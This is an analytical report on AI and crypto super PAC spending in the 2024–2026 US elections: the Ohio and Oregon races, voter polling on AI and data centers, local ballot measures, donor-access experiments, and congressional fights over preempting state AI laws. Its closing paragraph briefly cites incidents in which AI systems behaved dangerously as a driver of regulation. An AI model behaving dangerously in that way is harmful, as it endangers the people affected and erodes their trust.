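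The race does show that AI money can give an opponent a usable attack. Leaving the industry out of the ads, as Fairshake usually does, doesn't help when the backed candidate has already sided with the industry on construction that voters can see nearby.

### Ohio Senate, 2024 and 2026

Sherrod Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was one of the crypto industry's main critics in Congress. In 2024 Fairshake's network spent about $40 million to defeat him, in one of the most expensive Senate races ever. Polls that autumn were close, and Brown lost to Bernie Moreno, a car dealer, by 3.6 points. The industry took credit for the result, and Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

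Two years later Brown ran again, for the seat JD Vance had left to become vice president. He faced Jon Husted, the former lieutenant governor, whom Ohio's governor had appointed to it in January 2025. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million to oppose Brown or support Husted, which White calls the most the industry has ever spent on one race. Brown led by 2.6 points in the RealClear Polling average shortly before the election. CNN projected him the winner when he led 48.5 to 46.6 percent with 88 percent of votes counted, according to *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026).

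AI money went the other way, in much smaller amounts. Husted was the top target of AI-sceptical groups, which together spent nearly $10 million opposing candidates across the country. He had welcomed data centers as lieutenant governor, and the groups opposed him even though he later sponsored a bill to stop households paying for the power lines and grid upgrades that data centers need.

Comparing the two races is useful because the state, the candidate and the hostile industry were the same, while the political climate changed. Trump won Ohio by 11.2 points in 2024. By the summer of 2026 his approval rating was in the low 30s (Thompson Coburn, *Senate Shakeups Reshaping the 2026 Midterm Landscape*, 2026). David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the vote that Trump's collapse in popularity was the biggest factor in the race. Zuckerman and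 Tobias, in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio's 2026 U.S. Senate election* (2026), credited Brown's emphasis on affordability. That explanation partly overlaps with Niven's, because voters were blaming the party in power for prices.

Crypto spending rose by about 60 percent, or $24 million, but Brown's margin still improved by 5.5 points. The change in political climate outweighed any effect of the extra spending.

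The money may still have had an effect. In an October 2026 national poll, Emerson College Polling (2026) found voters favoring Democrats for Congress by 52 to 42. Republicans won the national House vote by two to three points in 2024, so the national margin had shifted nearly 13 points toward Democrats, more than twice the shift toward Brown in Ohio. The crypto money might explain some of Brown's smaller gain, as might Husted's long record in state office, which Moreno lacked. Brown also had less room to gain because he had already run far ahead of his party in 2024.

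Ohio also provides a check on the price-per-vote estimates. At $200 a vote, $64 million would have bought 320,000 votes. About 4.2 million people voted in Ohio's 2022 midterm, so that would be over seven points of vote share, or 15 points of margin. That would mean that without the crypto money, Brown would have won by about 17 points in a state that Trump had carried easily two years before, which is very hard to believe. Either returns fall steeply at this scale or the other side's spending cancelled most of the effect, and probably both. Estimates from ordinary amounts of advertising shouldn't be scaled up to sums like these.

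EconoTimes' *Brown's Ohio Win Is a Setback for Crypto, Digital Chamber Says* (2026) reports that the Digital Chamber, a crypto trade association, called Brown's return a major setback. White argues that it weakens Fairshake's hold on Congress, which depends on lawmakers fearing the group. The result is also a reason for caution about 2024, when Brown lost after $40 million was spent against him. That was a bad year for Democrats, and $64 million failed to beat him in a good one, so the spending may not have caused his 2024 defeat.

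### Oregon's 6th District, 2022

Oregon gained a House seat after the 2020 census, and nine Democrats ran in the new district's first primary. One of them, Carrick Flynn, had worked on pandemic prevention and AI policy and had never run for office. Protect Our Future, the super PAC that Sam Bankman-Fried funded, supplied most of the $12.3 million that outside groups spent for Flynn. House Majority PAC, which works with House Democratic leaders, added about $1 million, and Flynn's rivals jointly condemned it for taking sides. Outside groups spent $1.7 million for Andrea Salinas, a state legislator.

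Salinas won with about 36 percent of the vote to Flynn's 18. Flynn received roughly 13,000 votes, and outside groups spent more than $900 for each one. Few public polls show how support changed during the campaign.

Flynn seems to have lacked local support, which the ads could not supply. By mid-April, he had raised 60 percent more than Salinas in itemised contributions, the larger gifts that campaigns must list by donor. Only 2.5 percent of his came from within Oregon, compared with 80 percent of hers. Rivals presented him as a distant billionaire's candidate, and the volume of advertising itself drew news coverage. Some of Flynn's supporters concluded afterwards that a newcomer needs enough early money to be taken seriously, and that spending far more adds little or even does harm. Others thought the attempt was worthwhile, because Bankman-Fried had picked Flynn for their shared priorities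 and not for a high chance of winning.

Flynn did finish second out of nine, which an unknown candidate without money would be unlikely to do. But even if nobody would have voted for Flynn otherwise, $12.3 million yielded 18 points of vote share, or about 1.5 points per $1 million. Studies of television ads in general elections imply 0.6 to 0.9 points per $1 million. Primary ads may well work better than general-election ads, but in this race they were at most about twice as effective. The result doesn't fit an effect many times larger, which some voter-contact experiments would allow.

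The ceiling applies to the net effect, after any backlash, averaged over the whole $12.3 million. The first million could have had a much larger effect than the last, as Jacobson found for little-known challengers, but we can't tell from the totals when more spending stopped helping.

Like Flynn, Bores had millions of dollars from people outside the district who cared about AI, and he won 35 percent of the vote while under heavy attack. But he was already a local legislator with a bill to his name. In 2022 Salinas had that advantage over Flynn.

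### What hand-picked races can and can't establish

These four races are famous because the sums were large or the result embarrassed someone, so they are a poor sample. Leading the Future's three wins in the March primaries in Texas and North Carolina attracted far less attention, and a list drawn from headlines will always include too many expensive failures. A success rate for AI and crypto money estimated from these four races would be far below the true one.

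A single loss is also weaker evidence than it seems that the money had no effect. Suppose a race looks tied before the spending starts, and results typically differ from expectations by five points. If the money has no effect, the candidate it supports loses half the time. The table compares that with the chance of losing if the money helps.

| True effect of the money on the margin | Chance that the backed candidate still loses | How much a loss favours "no effect" |
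|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 45% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 2.7 points | 29% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 5 points | 16% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 10 points | 2% | 22 to 1 |

The second row matches the generous estimate for South Carolina. Someone who thought it equally likely that the AI money added 2.7 points or nothing should raise the probability of nothing to only about 63 percent after seeing Graham lose. Even that is too high, because the national swing surprised forecasters in the same direction. A loss is strong evidence only against very large effects, which is why Ohio and Oregon are the most informative of the four races.

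Single races can disprove sweeping claims. These show that a big budget does not guarantee a win in a House primary, and that opposing the crypto industry does not always end a career. Single races can also show how events unfold. In New York, the other AI network responded to an attack within about two months, and its response grew larger than the attack. In South Carolina, an opponent turned the donors' names into a slogan.

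These races can't show how often such things happen, or how many votes a slogan about donors moves. In New York, the rival networks' polls, taken at about the same time, differed by nine points on Bores's support, more than twice the margin that decided the race. To find out whether its ads worked, a network would have to hire one independent pollster before the first ad and have it ask the same questions until the vote, ideally also in a similar district with no ads. The network would also have to publish the results even if they were unfavorable.

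## Surveys on AI and on the money behind it

In South Carolina, Annie Andrews used a slogan about her opponent's AI donors, but one race can't show how many votes such an attack moves. Surveys and experiments give better evidence. Most Americans were worried about AI in 2026, and towns that voted on data centers almost always rejected them. The evidence that AI money loses a candidate votes is much weaker, mainly because few voters know who pays for the ads they see.

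The backlash hypothesis holds that the source of the money can lose a candidate more votes than the ads win. Some of its advocates have a stake in it. Gage reports that Guardrails Alliance says its goal is to "make AI money politically toxic". In March, Brad Carson of Public First told Transformer that Alex Bores was leading in New York because of the attacks on him, although two rival polls had him at 11 percent. According to Stan, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

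### Opinion of AI

In a national poll of adults published on March 30, Quinnipiac University (2026) found low trust in AI and more concern than excitement about it. Fortune (2026) reported a poll the same month in which registered voters liked AI less than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which 38 percent viewed favourably and 56 percent negatively. By September, more than 75 percent of respondents to a CNN poll had fears and concerns about AI's growth, according to Rouhandeh.

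In the POLITICO Poll of April 2026, republished in Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), 49 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 46 percent of Trump voters said AI was developing too quickly. (Public First, the firm that ran the poll, is separate from the AI network of the same name.) Two-thirds of respondents wanted lawmakers either to impose strict regulations or to set broad principles. This doesn't show majority support for strict rules, because the total includes people who chose broad principles, and Leading the Future could describe its own national framework that way.

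Some polls look better for the industry. In June, the communications firm Narrative Strategies asked 1,033 registered voters, "Overall, do you have a favorable or unfavorable view of artificial intelligence?" and 55 percent chose favourable, against 37 percent unfavourable. The sample had only 118 independents, but 53 percent of them also chose favourable, so weighting doesn't explain the difference from the bleaker polls. Perhaps people who find a chatbot useful also fear what the industry is building.

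Opinion of data centers depends partly on who seems to be behind them. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that views swung in a February POLITICO poll when the question tied projects to President Trump. The Rainey Center told voters that Trump had announced a pledge requiring technology companies to build their own power plants for data centers. Although the pledge was meant to protect everyone's electricity bills, 65 percent of Republicans supported it, compared with 46 percent of Democrats.

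### Data centers as a reason for voting

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their choice, according to Gage. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported a figure of over half. The networks have long shared their exit polling, so both figures probably come from the same interviews.

Other questions produced very small numbers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, whose Republican firm Cygnal polled after the election.

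| Survey | Date | What it asked | Result for AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | November 2026 | How much of a factor they were in the respondent's vote | 56% crucial or major |
| NBC national poll | October 2026 | The most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal | November 2026 | What drove the respondent's vote | 1%, the lowest of the options |

The exit poll question overstates how much AI mattered to voters. Respondents could call AI a major factor without ranking it against other issues, so the same person could also call prices, health care and immigration major factors. The question also brought up AI with people who might not have thought of it. Carson, whose network wants AI to matter in elections, has acknowledged that many voters don't raise AI unprompted but care about it once someone mentions it, according to techyes (2026). And people often choose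 a candidate first, usually by party, and then agree with whatever reasons fit the choice.

Even a sincere reason for a vote affects the result only if the voter would otherwise have voted differently. If one in 50 of the 56 percent had switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of data centers, 1.1 percent of the electorate would have switched and the margin would have moved by 2.2 points, enough to decide only the closest races. If one in ten had switched, the margin would have moved by 11 points, about the size of the Democrats' lead in Emerson's national polls that year. CBS News found that most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

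Questions that allow only one answer err in the other direction. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, points out that voters complain about them mainly because of electricity prices, and that a plurality in the October poll named the cost of living as their top concern. A voter angry about a power bill would be counted in that group. The 1 to 3 percent figure is therefore too low, but these polls can't show by how much.

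The advocacy group Climate Power released a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). This advantage measures which party voters prefer on the issue, but doesn't show that the issue changed their vote.

Analysts disagreed about how much AI affected the election. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. PBS News (2026) noted in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned on hard-line positions against data centers. Hashim judged that AI decided few votes outside local contests, and Buchanan's poll is consistent with that view.

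The results fit the sceptics' view somewhat better. Reason cites an analysis of ad data, posted on X the day after the vote, in which Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Candidates in hard races may have raised the issue more often, which would bias that comparison. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, which left Democrats with little to attack. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) supports this. It found that candidates' online posts on the subject went from mostly positive in 2024 to significantly negative in 2026, with Republicans more negative than Democrats. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more sceptical of data centers before election day, but Abbott lost and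 Shapiro won.

### Forty of 41 local votes

Ballot measures avoid most of these problems because they record votes on the issue itself. In November 2026, 41 local measures in 10 states dealt with data centers, and the side opposing development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments.

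Voters who are unsure about a measure often vote no. This could explain some of the 13 rejections, but not the 27 approvals.

Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some of the Illinois questions were only advisory. Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Granville and Piqua, banned them outright. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter (Merchant, 2026, *A generative election*).

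This near-sweep is about what you would expect from opinion polls. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose a data center in their community, and a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones. If opposition averages 70 percent across towns, with a standard deviation of 10 points, about one town in 44 would have a majority in favour of a data center. The towns that voted also aren't a random sample, because the measures often came up where a fight was already under way.

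Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in how they voted on the measures, so the Democratic wave doesn't explain the results. But this also limits what we can infer about candidate races, because voters have little reason to switch parties over an issue on which both parties' voters agree. Opposing a nearby building is also different from supporting safety rules on AI models, which the two main networks are fighting about.

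### Polls on candidates with AI backing

Few pollsters have asked directly whether AI money would put voters off a candidate. The POLITICO Poll came closest. Tavern Research asked related questions in a poll for Demand Progress, which campaigns against preemption, and so did Verasight in *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026).

| Poll | Date and sample | What it described | Result |
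|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress | November 24–25, 2025; 2,257 likely voters, online | A Democratic member of Congress who supported a bill to stop states regulating AI | 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents less likely to support |
| POLITICO Poll | April 2026; American adults | A candidate backed by a group seeking looser AI rules, against one backed by a group seeking stricter rules | Respondents much less likely to choose the first |
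| Verasight | May 13–18, 2026; 1,000 people | A candidate whose campaign used AI to make its materials | 44.7% less likely to support |

The Demand Progress question is about a candidate's vote in Congress, and Verasight's is about campaigns that use AI tools, so neither measures how people react to money. All three share the exit poll's weakness, which is that someone who says they would be "less likely" to support a candidate may never have intended to, or may vote for the candidate anyway because of party.

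The POLITICO matchup also told respondents where the money came from, which most real voters don't know. In the same poll, only 9 percent of Americans had heard of Leading the Future and 3 percent had heard of Fairshake, compared with 48 percent for the National Rifle Association. Asked which groups were spending the most on the midterms, 29 percent picked oil and gas, more than picked AI or crypto. Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told POLITICO that until people realise where money comes from, "a lot of people don't judge it".

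Voters dislike political money in general, not just money from the AI industry. Another POLITICO poll article (US News RSS, *Poll*, 2026) reported that 72 percent of Americans think there is too much money in politics and 5 percent disagree. If both candidates have wealthy outside supporters, as Micah Lasher and Bores did in New York, voters' objections to the money may largely cancel out.

### Experiments on who paid for an ad

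Political scientists tested the effect of an ad's sponsor before AI super PACs existed. Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov published the best-known experiment in 2012. Washington Monthly's *Are attack ads by independent groups more effective* (2012) reports that survey respondents saw a positive ad for each of two candidates and then an attack on one of them. The researchers randomly varied whether the attack named no sponsor, the opposing candidate, or an invented group called "Citizens for a Better State Government", and kept the rest of the ad identical.

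An attack ad's benefit to the side that runs it has two parts:

*net benefit = support the target loses − support the attacker's own candidate loses*

Brooks and Murov found that attack ads hurt the targeted candidate about equally whoever sponsored them. The backlash against the opposing candidate was larger when that candidate sponsored the ad than when an unfamiliar group did, because viewers punished them for going negative, as The Dartmouth's *Study examines attack advertisement funding* (2012) also reports.

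Lesenyie found in *Reading the Fine Print?* that people generally judged unknown groups credible and took their advice, but a significant number rejected the same argument when it came from a group they distrusted. A bland name therefore helps most when voters would dislike the real backer. AI groups have names like Think Big and American Mission. Federal law requires a television ad to identify the group responsible, but that does not reveal backers such as Marc Andreessen or Greg Brockman.

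Naming the donors removes some of this protection. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack ad from an unknown group and varied how much they learned about the interests behind it. Those who saw the donors' identities were more supportive of the attacked candidate, according to the abstract on Election Law Blog. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) compared an invented candidate's ad with a group's ad. Some participants learned about the group's donors from a news report or a disclaimer in the ad. The group's attack worked better than the candidate's among people who weren't given this information, and equally well among those who were.

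Disclosure weakened the ad but didn't make it backfire. A group whose donors are disclosed still benefits about as much as a candidate would from the same attack. Ridout and colleagues also found that disclosure didn't give groups with small donors an advantage over groups with large ones. That is discouraging for Guardrails Alliance and similar groups, which might hope voters would trust their money more.

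These experiments may understate the penalty for AI money, since they didn't test donors from an industry as unpopular as AI is now. They probably overstate it in other ways, because respondents read about the donors as part of the study, while a real viewer has to come across the information and remember it. The experiments also tested attack ads, but Leading the Future spent most of its candidate money supporting candidates. No published experiment appears to have measured how voters' support for a real candidate changes when they are told that an AI super PAC is backing that candidate.

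### Ads that leave AI out

Most ads funded by the AI industry appear to have been about topics other than AI, although nobody has published a full count by topic. In Illinois, ads promoted Democratic candidates' records, including votes for the Affordable Care Act, according to Political Bytes (2026). The attacks on Bores were a partial exception. An early one argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (WYSU, 2026).

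Light-regulation groups have good reason to keep AI out of their ads, because their position is not popular. A viewer of an American Mission ad about health care has no reason to think about AI, so the ad should persuade about as well as any other. A backlash can then start only if an opponent or a journalist connects the candidate to the donors.

The size of the backlash needed to wipe out the gain depends on how many people learn of the connection. Suppose a group's ads add half a point to its candidate's vote share, or one point of margin. At the prices super PACs pay, that takes roughly $1 million to $2 million in a House race. The loss among voters who know about the money must then be:

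*break-even loss = 0.5 points / share of voters who know*

| Share of voters who know | Loss among them that cancels the ads' gain |
|---|---|
| 9% | 5.6 points |
| 25% | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 1.0 point |
| 80% | 0.6 points |

The 9 percent row uses the share of Americans who had heard of Leading the Future in April. The share who knew which candidate it supported in their own district must usually have been smaller. In an ordinary House race, the spending would therefore have to repel a large fraction of the few people who knew about it to cancel that gain. In a famous race where half the voters hear a nickname like "Data Center Darline", a loss of one point among them is enough, and late-deciding voters could plausibly supply it.

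Publicizing a candidate's donors also leaves the opponent less airtime for other issues. Andrews and her allies named Graham's donors in airtime they could have used to talk about prices, which more voters gave as their main concern.

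## How lawmakers respond to the money

Politicians know who pays for campaign ads, even though few voters do. AI money could therefore change laws without changing who wins elections, if lawmakers vote differently to avoid becoming the target of such ads. Good evidence shows that donors get meetings more easily, but the evidence that their money changes lawmakers' votes is weaker. Congress repeatedly declined to pass the federal law the AI industry most wanted, which would have overridden state AI rules.

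### The deterrence argument

The idea that a few expensive attacks can discipline a whole legislature comes from crypto's 2024 campaign. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, and Daniel Eth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, describe roughly the same steps:

1. An industry builds a fund much larger than an ordinary candidate's budget.
2. It spends heavily against a few prominent critics, on whatever subject hurts them most. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a California congresswoman and crypto critic who was running for the Senate. Its ads accused her of mistreating her staff and left crypto out. She finished third in the primary.
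3. Other politicians expect the same treatment if they cross the industry. They may believe this even if Porter would have lost anyway.
4. When a bill comes up that few voters care about, those politicians vote the industry's way or stay quiet, and the industry doesn't have to spend anything more.

An industry group's threat to run ads against lawmakers works only if they believe the group will carry it out. The issue must also matter little to voters, because otherwise siding with the industry could lose lawmakers more votes than the ads would. And no rival group can be offering to protect lawmakers who refuse.

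The crypto group Fairshake reported $193 million in cash at the start of 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). *Crypto Built Political Machine That Reshaped U.S. Elections*, from the trade site Blockport, reports that a Fairshake affiliate spent $2.8 million opposing Representative Al Green of Texas after he voted against two crypto bills.

Even a credible threat may be small for most lawmakers, as a rough calculation shows:

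*expected cost of defiance = chance of becoming a target × fall in the chance of winning if attacked*

Suppose 150 lawmakers defy an industry that can afford three attacks of $8 million each. Each lawmaker then has a 2 percent chance of becoming a target. If every $1 million moves the margin by half a point, an attack moves it by four points, which in a tied primary cuts the target's chance of winning from 50 to about 35 percent. Defying the industry therefore lowers a lawmaker's chance of winning by an average of about 0.3 percentage points (2 percent of 15), which is little reason to change a vote.

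The calculation is different for a bill's author, because the industry is far more likely to target them. Alex Bores faced nearly the full cost. Deterrence should therefore affect who writes and leads AI bills more than how other members vote, unless those members greatly overestimate their own risk of being targeted.

AI only partly meets the condition about voters. In an October 2026 New York Times/Siena poll, less than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their choice (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). But most voters have an opinion on AI, and an opponent can remind them of a lawmaker's unpopular vote.

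### Public First's offer of protection

Eth expected the AI industry to become about as dominant in politics as crypto, but changed that forecast in late 2025, when Public First announced plans to spend $50 million to $100 million against Leading the Future. A lawmaker whose voters want regulation has to choose between the two if all the money opposes it, but with money on both sides, the lawmaker can side with the voters and still have outside help.

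Eth also expected Public First to get more for each dollar than Leading the Future. Because returns diminish, a group with half the budget should have more than half the effect. Leading the Future would also have to divide its money among more issues, including energy and data centers. And politicians had always assumed that AI companies could spend heavily on elections, but large sums on the other side would surprise them.

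Some of these predictions came true. Public First's network spent about three-quarters as much on candidates as Leading the Future's, while Eth had considered a figure of half. Leading the Future's network set up a separate super PAC for data centers. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, a California legislator known for AI safety bills, who was running for Congress (Hashim and Irwin).

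Bores's loss is the hardest case for the theory of protection, because he had Public First's help. A cautious legislator could conclude from it either that help will arrive or that it won't be enough. But Micah Lasher, who beat him, does not seem to have drawn the lesson the industry intended, since he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies in October.

Eth also predicted that spending by both sides would make AI more important to voters, which would push politicians toward public opinion. The Siena result gives little support to this prediction, at least as measured by voters' top issue.

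### Donors and access

In Alexander's account, ordinary political giving has a milder effect than deterrence. He says that when an unfamiliar bill comes up, a lawmaker takes the donor's call first and listens to the donor longest. Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested this in a randomised experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, asked 191 House offices of the same party to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone due to attend had given money to political campaigns. Emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices described the attendees as donors, while emails to the rest called them constituents.

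| Most senior person the group met | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether the group got a meeting, but a large effect on whom it met. The counts are small (eight offices versus three in the second row), but chance alone would produce a gap like that less than once in 100 tries.

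The emails did not mention whether the donors had given to the lawmaker they wanted to meet. Kalla and Broockman point out that an office might respond because a donor could give to the lawmaker next time, or to an opponent. Responding out of concern that a donor might fund an opponent is a small version of deterrence. Some staff, however, may have assumed that the group's members had already given to their boss.

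The experiment can't show whether access changes policy. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, the rate was the same in both groups, and the House never voted on the bill. Access through donations is also probably worth less to AI companies than to a dozen constituents, because a senator will usually take a call from the head of OpenAI, donor or not.

### Do companies profit when their candidates win?

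If contributions reliably bought favours, a company's share price should rise when a candidate it supported wins. Comparing companies that back many winners with companies that back few would be misleading, because large, successful firms give more and choose more carefully. In a 2020 study that they summarised for the Cato Institute, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch avoided this problem by looking at very close elections, where luck largely decides the winner.

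A study of nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades found that shares in companies whose candidate barely won did no better than shares in companies whose candidate barely lost. This held for large and small firms, for Senate and governors' races, and for elections before and after *Citizens United*. A second method, which tracked share prices as betting odds shifted during Senate campaigns, also found almost no effect.

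Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion with a similar method. In close special elections for Congress, companies that had backed the winner gained 1.7 to 6.8 percent in value relative to those that had backed the loser. Special elections suit this method because no other races are decided on the same day. But there are few of them, and small samples often produce exaggerated estimates. Gains that large would also make it very hard to explain why companies give so little.

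*Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* took a third approach, and its results are consistent with those of Fowler and colleagues. It examined the dates of major rule changes that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving and found no apparent effect on the share prices of the firms involved.

AI donors could still get a good return. Fowler and colleagues could exclude only effects larger than 0.3 percent of a company's value for each additional friendly official. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). For a company that size, 0.3 percent is $3.9 billion, nearly 50 times what all the AI super PACs spent on federal candidates in the cycle. Fowler and colleagues also studied ordinary contributions to candidates, which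 the law caps, not super PAC campaigns of several million dollars.

### Crypto money and the stablecoin vote

The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, set federal rules for stablecoins, digital currencies pegged to the dollar. Quartz (2025) credited crypto's 2024 election spending with helping to elect the friendlier Congress that passed it. Democratic votes are a better test of the spending's influence than Republican votes, which are weak evidence because President Trump backed the bill and his family had crypto investments.

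Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Break Everything*, studied the votes of 212 House Democrats, 102 of whom supported the bill. They added up the crypto money each member had received since the 2022 cycle, including super PAC spending on the member's behalf, and subtracted spending against the member. Their model also controlled for ideology, the share of high-income households in the district and its Hispanic population. Each additional $1,000 in this net total was associated with 0.2 percent higher odds of a yes vote.

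For a member who was otherwise equally likely to vote yes or no, $100,000 would raise the chance of a yes from 50 to about 55 percent, and $1 million would raise it to about 88 percent. More than half of members got under $10,000, which would change the chance by at most half a percentage point, and only about 42 got $100,000 or more.

If the whole relationship is causal and each of those 42 received $500,000, the money would account for about ten of their votes and a few more among everyone else. The bill passed the House by 308 to 122, so it would have passed without those votes.

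The relationship is probably not all causal. Donors favour politicians who already agree with them, and a general measure of ideology doesn't capture a member's views on crypto. The Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill* reports that Senator Bill Hagerty, who introduced the GENIUS Act, had received $98,000 from crypto executives in 2023 and 2024, and that two co-sponsors had received $85,300 and $64,700. Those donations look like support for existing allies. The House data also include donations through the end of July 2025, about two weeks after the vote, so some of the money may have been a reward for it.

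Comparing members by how much they received could also understate the effect of crypto money, because a large reserve may frighten every lawmaker, including those who never received or faced any crypto spending. Kalla and Broockman make this point about donations generally.

Two other results are hard to explain by fear of attack ads. Ferguson and colleagues found that a member's last winning margin did not help predict the vote, although members in close seats should have the most to fear from a November campaign. (Members in safe seats can still lose primaries.) Democratic support for crypto's larger bill also barely grew after the industry's 2024 victories. In May 2024, 71 House Democrats voted for a bill dividing up the regulation of crypto markets, and in July 2025, 78 voted for its successor, the CLARITY Act. The bills were not identical, and the first vote came after Porter's loss,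 though before Sherrod Brown's.

The crypto industry tried to connect votes with money. Before a key Senate procedural vote on the GENIUS Act, Stand With Crypto announced that it would count the vote in its ratings of lawmakers (The Nation (2025)). The top two Senate Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Dick Durbin, voted no anyway, although Ferguson and colleagues name Schumer among the party leaders who receive a great deal of crypto money.

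Crypto companies also spent over $2 million lobbying the Senate on the bill, White found, and the majority leader, John Thune, won some Democratic votes by promising a chance to amend it, then withdrawing the offer. Traditional banks, the obvious source of opposing money, held back partly because the bill appeared to stop stablecoin issuers from paying interest. Crypto therefore faced no well-funded opponent like Public First in AI.

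Party mattered more on the CLARITY Act. Josh Vlasto, speaking for a nonprofit tied to Fairshake, had said it would be "the most important vote members will take this Congress" (Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*). In May 2026 the Senate Banking Committee approved it with the votes of all 13 Republicans and two of the 11 Democrats (Axios' *GOP to crypto*, 2026). A month later the full Senate had still not voted on it, even though Fairshake had just spent over $12 million helping Barry Moore win a Republican Senate runoff in Alabama (CryptoSlate's *Crypto PACs are helping Senators win US primaries*).

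Crypto's clearest gain came from replacing a senator. After Bernie Moreno beat Brown in 2024, he joined the Banking Committee, voted for the GENIUS Act and co-wrote the draft behind the Senate's market bill, according to White. Brown's return in 2026 also weakens the industry's threat to unseat its opponents, since he was the best-known lawmaker its money had helped defeat.

### Preemption in Congress

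The AI industry's attempts to override state laws give a rough before-and-after test of super PAC money.

| Attempt | AI super PACs at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, mid-2025 | Leading the Future did not exist | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| New preemption language, late 2025 | Leading the Future had about $50 million and had spent almost none of it | Congress did not pass it |
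| Three-year freeze in a House draft, June 2026 | Both main networks were spending heavily | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | The election was over | Would set a federal floor; not yet law |

The Senate voted on the moratorium in July 2025, a month before Leading the Future launched, so fear of that network can't have influenced the vote. Industry money had already reached senators by other routes. In October 2024, Sam Altman gave the legal maximum to two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn (Massoglia). Cruz later championed the moratorium, and Blackburn led the effort to remove it.

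The 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium overstates how many senators opposed it. Once a compromise between Cruz and Blackburn collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain by defending it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The one holdout, Thom Tillis, had just announced that he would not seek re-election. Altman also gave Tillis the maximum donation in 2025, another gift that may have followed a politician's position instead of causing it.

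Republican leaders tried again that November, hoping to attach the language to the annual defence bill (Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but the final version left it out. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast (2026), *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

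In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for requiring audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

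Trahan's November revision of a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, instead sets a federal minimum that states could exceed. The terms on offer moved from a ten-year ban with nothing in return to this minimum while AI super PACs spent $80 million. The spending may have slowed that shift, but it didn't reverse it. Hashim and Irwin attribute much of the shift to incidents in which AI systems behaved dangerously and to voters' demand for regulation. The expectation of a Democratic Congress must also have helped.

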